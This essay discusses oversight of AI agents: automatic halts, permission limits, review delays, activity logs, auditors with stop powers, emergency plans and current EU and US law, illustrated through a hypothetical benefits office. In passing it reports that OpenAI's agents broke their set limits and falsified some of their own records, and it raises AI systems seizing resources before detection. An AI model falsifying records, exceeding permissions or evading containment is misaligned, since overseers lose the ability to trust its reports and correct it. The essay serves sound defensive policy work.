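A week-long trial without agents each year can warn an organisation that it is losing the ability to do the work itself. The organisation also needs ways to stop, question and undo what its agents do the rest of the year. Few safeguards have been tested under controlled conditions with AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from other industries and from incidents in which a safeguard was missing.

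Suppose a benefits office pays 40,000 people and uses agents to deal with changes in their circumstances. The agents read letters and payslips, update each claimant's income, and can suspend payments. On a normal day they suspend about 20.

### Limits for agents that act too fast

An automatic halt stops agents when a count or an amount reaches a preset level, as exchanges stop trading after a large fall in prices. The office could set its agents to stop after 40 suspensions in a day, twice the usual number. They would then stop without anyone first having to notice a problem and decide to act, which usually takes up most of the correction time.

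*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using controls that the agent cannot tamper with. It also describes milder steps than a shutdown, such as slowing an agent down or cutting off its access to sensitive records. Staff may be more willing to use a control that doesn't stop the whole office's work.

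Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an automatic shutdown works only if someone can specify the trigger beforehand, which is hard when agents face unfamiliar situations. Stopping can also do harm. If the agents also release the monthly payments, a halt could leave 40,000 people without money, so the office needs a fallback, such as paying everyone the same amount as last month.

Limits on spending and access help even when nobody has foreseen the fault. An agent that can only suspend payments cannot delete a claimant's file or send her a bill. The failures at Knight Capital and OpenAI were worse because such limits were missing. Organisations tend to loosen these limits because they are inconvenient. The Singapore Consensus reports that the Chinese company Huawei Cloud warns its customers "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

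A delay can protect people from acts that would be hard to reverse, but only if someone uses the time to check them. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such delays to quarantine, when ships waited outside a harbour because checking them took longer than sailing. The office could write to each claimant 14 days before a suspension takes effect. If a typical payment is £15 a day, this would cost £210 for each correct suspension, or about £1 million a year for 5,000 of them, unless the office recovers the money later.

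### Help for overloaded reviewers

Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions, so it may help to ask people to approve the rule an agent will follow. A supervisor at the office could approve "suspend a payment only if a payslip and the tax record agree" and then see only the exceptions. Singapore's guidance for organisations, which the Singapore Consensus summarises, lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user as occasions for human approval.

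An agent can still depart from a plan after a reviewer approves it, and someone may try to exploit the reviewer. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to wear reviewers down with requests or show them summaries that look harmless.

Automated reviewers don't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment one blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. A less formal test suggests that such results may not hold in a new setting. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Anthropic repeated its vending-machine experiment with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. The business did much better in Anthropic's offices, but in a trial at the Wall Street Journal the agents lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the second agent contributed. Still, an organisation should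 test an automated reviewer in the setting where it will be used.

Practice could keep human reviewers capable, and an office can measure whether it does by planting errors in their cases. If the office adds five false suspensions a week to an officer's cases, she will have seen 100 after 20 weeks. If she catches 60, her true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If that rate fell from one year to the next, the office would have reason to give her more cases to decide without the agent. The test becomes less useful if she learns to recognise planted cases, so they need to resemble the agents' real mistakes.

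Another approach is to give agents more freedom as they prove reliable, and take it away automatically after a security problem. This avoids asking people to approve thousands of routine actions. But a good record on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how an agent will handle rare ones, and it may no longer apply after the supplier changes the model.

### Records for when nobody answers for the harm

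Agent identification means an agent carries proof of what it is, whom it acts for, what it may do and until when. A bank that receives a request about a claimant could check that the request comes from the benefits office's agent. The Singapore Consensus reports growing agreement that agents should identify themselves as agents instead of logging in as if they were the user. But many agents exist only briefly and can start copies of themselves, which makes it hard to give each one a lasting identity.

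Proof of identity also leaves legal questions open. Blycha and colleagues note that current systems can confirm that someone authorised an agent, but not whether that person had the right to do so or who is legally responsible for the agent. They want every agent registered to an identified person or organisation, and other organisations to give access only to registered agents. This would make anonymous agents less useful, but people who want to hide what they are doing would be the least likely to register.

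Activity logs let people reconstruct what an agent did. At the benefits office, the log should include the documents the agent read, the income it recorded and the instruction it was following. The agent's own explanation is less reliable, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a separate system to write the log, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records. Logs also hold private information, so keeping everything creates a new target for thieves.

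Someone has to be responsible for acting on these records. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that an agent keeps its instruction but not the purpose behind it, and may run long after the person who set it up has changed jobs. They propose a register in which each agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. In a survey they cite, 82% of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved, and only about one in five had a process for retiring them. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat its figures as rough.

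A named person would also be responsible for each consequential decision. Before letting agents suspend payments, the head of the office would record the evidence, any objections, who made the decision, and whether it could still be stopped and undone. She would add the result later. Objections have to come before the decision, from people who cannot lose their jobs for raising them. Similarly, any worker on Toyota's production lines can pull a cord to stop production, and nobody may punish them for it.

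A named owner can become a scapegoat, or may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate down by refusing the sickest. To avoid this, Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge how someone made a decision, not only how it turned out. They also say that a record achieves little if it can never lead to a correction or a penalty.

Liability gives the owner's employer a financial reason to prevent harm, and insurance makes the cost predictable. An insurer could also refuse to cover an office that keeps no logs or has no way to halt its agents. But the Singapore Consensus calls methods for pricing agents' failures "nascent". Suppose a serious failure would cost £2 million. The expected yearly loss is £2,000 if the yearly chance of failure is 0.1%, and £100,000 if it is 5%. An insurer that can't tell which chance applies may charge too much or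 refuse cover. Copies of an agent can also fail together, so one faulty model could lead to claims from hundreds of offices in the same week.

### Outside auditors with the power to stop a system

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic cites bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have advantages beyond access: they don't depend on the bank for their pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can block some of the bank's actions.

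The proposal would put a similar team inside each leading AI company, funded by a pool that all the companies pay into. The team could stop its company from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. Companies could agree to this by contract without waiting for legislation. But a company that faced an expensive stop might withdraw from the contract, so a lasting arrangement would need a law.

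Experience from other industries supports independent oversight, but shows that legal powers are not enough. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose whether anyone has ever used or tested a stop. They call their historical examples "principles, not proof", and disclose that three members of their group work on tools for reviewing decisions.

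They also want companies to publish two durations for each new generation of models. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents it set beforehand.

Suppose a company builds a model every four months and one team needs six months to check each one. After two years, the company has built six models and the team has checked three. The team won't finish checking the sixth model until 16 months after it was built. More teams could clear the backlog, but the company would still build a newer model before each review ended.

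A growing gap between the two times is a sign that checking is falling behind. It doesn't measure safety, because a review's length doesn't show whether it caught the main danger. Companies could also manipulate the figures, for example by starting to count the building time late. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an outside supervisor to measure both times, and each company to announce which checks it must finish before taking the next step. A company can publish the times on its own, but it will be reluctant to wait for the checks if its rivals don't.

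### Emergency plans

In July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face breach, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Developers and governments also disagreed about the warning signs. The report, from the research organisation RAND, recommends set procedures for escalating a problem, regular exercises, protection for employees who speak up, and possibly compulsory reporting to governments.

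OpenAI's experience shows why a threshold would help. A rule to stop all tests after any unauthorised internet access would have applied from 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach. It would also have stopped tests over harmless mistakes, and managers who lose work to false alarms may weaken the rule. Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

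### One fault at the benefits office

Suppose the supplier updates the office's agents on a Sunday night, and they start treating yearly incomes as monthly ones. Without safeguards, they would suspend 600 payments by Monday lunchtime.

| When | Safeguard | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Decision record | The named owner should test the update on old cases first; she skips the test, and the record shows it |
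| Monday, 9:20 | Halt fixed in advance | The agents stop after 40 suspensions |
| Monday, 9:30 | Emergency plan | Payments continue at last month's amount, and staff handle urgent changes by hand |
| Monday afternoon | Activity log | Staff find every decision based on the misreading, including those about people who have not complained |
| The next 14 days | Delay | Staff withdraw the wrongful suspensions before anyone loses money |
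| The following month | Outside auditor | The auditor sees that the owner skipped the test and keeps the agents off until someone has done it |

A smaller fault would not trigger the halt. Suppose the agents misread only the incomes of people with two jobs, which adds five wrongful suspensions a day and brings the daily total to 25, well below the limit of 40. If an officer examines two suspensions a day, chosen at random, she has an 89% chance of opening at least one wrongful case in a five-day week. If she recognises only half of the wrongful cases she opens, her chance of finding the fault is 65% in the first week and 88% by the end of the second. Because of the 14-day delay, she has that second week before the first claimant loses any money.

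The office's safeguards work less well when the fault is in another organisation's system. The office can halt its own agents, but not a bank's agent that sends it false information. Reid and colleagues conclude that organisations whose agents deal with one another increasingly depend on shared rules, because none of them can control the whole system.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

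A stricter proposal is not to build the most independent agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* argues that the risk to people rises as users give up more control, and gives most weight to safety because a threat to human life also threatens everything else people value. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. They describe a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. The benefits office's agents would meet this description if they could decide for themselves that catching fraud mattered more than paying people on time, and nobody could overrule them.

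According to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, supporters of full autonomy say it could help researchers understand human intelligence, and that powerful AI could compensate for human error and irrationality. Others think artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, would be fully autonomous by nature, so a ban would rule out a goal that several companies are pursuing. The paper argues that people should keep some control even over such a system.

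*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) identifies a more specific drawback of the proposed ban on agents adjusting their own objectives. Some choices are hard because the options are good in such different ways that neither is clearly better, like paying a doubtful claim quickly or checking it thoroughly. An agent may be able to resolve such a choice only by adjusting its objectives. The paper leaves open whether this ability is worth the risk, since changing objectives would be harder to track, and suggests that people may want to keep some of these choices for themselves. For a public office, this is a strong reason to accept the ban, because elected politicians should decide how to balance fast payment against fraud prevention.

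Giving up control may not always increase risk. Letting a classifier approve commands takes that decision away from the user but can still make her safer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* is more convincing about people keeping the power to set an agent's goals, stop it and overrule it than about people approving every step.

A ban on fully autonomous agents would also leave most of the present problem unsolved. The faulty agents at the benefits office are only semi-autonomous, and OpenAI's agents broke limits that people had set for them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that autonomy can amplify both the benefits and the harms of AI. That is a reason to match safeguards to how much an agent can do, even if nobody builds a fully autonomous one.

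### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. High-risk systems include those that affect access to essential services, which would include the benefits office's agents. The EU has postponed the duty, so it would apply to them from December 2027.

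Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap in the Act between designing for oversight and carrying it out. An office that uses a high-risk system must assign trained people with enough authority to oversee it, and must suspend the system if serious risks appear. But the Act does not clearly oblige the office to adopt the oversight measures the supplier has specified. A supplier could therefore build in a 14-day delay that the office might be free to turn off.

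Article 14 also assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and return the system to a safe state. This is realistic for a program that scores one application at a time, but much less so for agents that have already sent letters and shared data with other offices. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before using it. Gardhouse and colleagues say this suits agents badly, because agents' behaviour may change regularly while the assessment happens only once or occasionally.

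The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models separately requires the companies that make them to address the risk of losing control, but gives little detail on how to oversee or stop agents. These companies must keep assessing risks after release, often without being able to see how an office uses their model. The office has that information but fewer duties to act on it.

Some US states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident if it causes death or injury. A break-in that physically hurts nobody would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer. AB 316, a California law that took effect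 the same month, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened. Illinois has chosen annual audits, which can reveal poor procedures but are too infrequent to catch most faults in time. For example, OpenAI's 54-day correction time could fall entirely between two audits.

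California's transparency law and the RAISE Act mainly regulate companies that train very large models. That makes sense for dangers that come from a model's abilities, but how dangerous an agent is also depends on what its user lets it do. The benefits office's agents could wrongly suspend hundreds of payments even if they ran on a model far too small for either law to cover.
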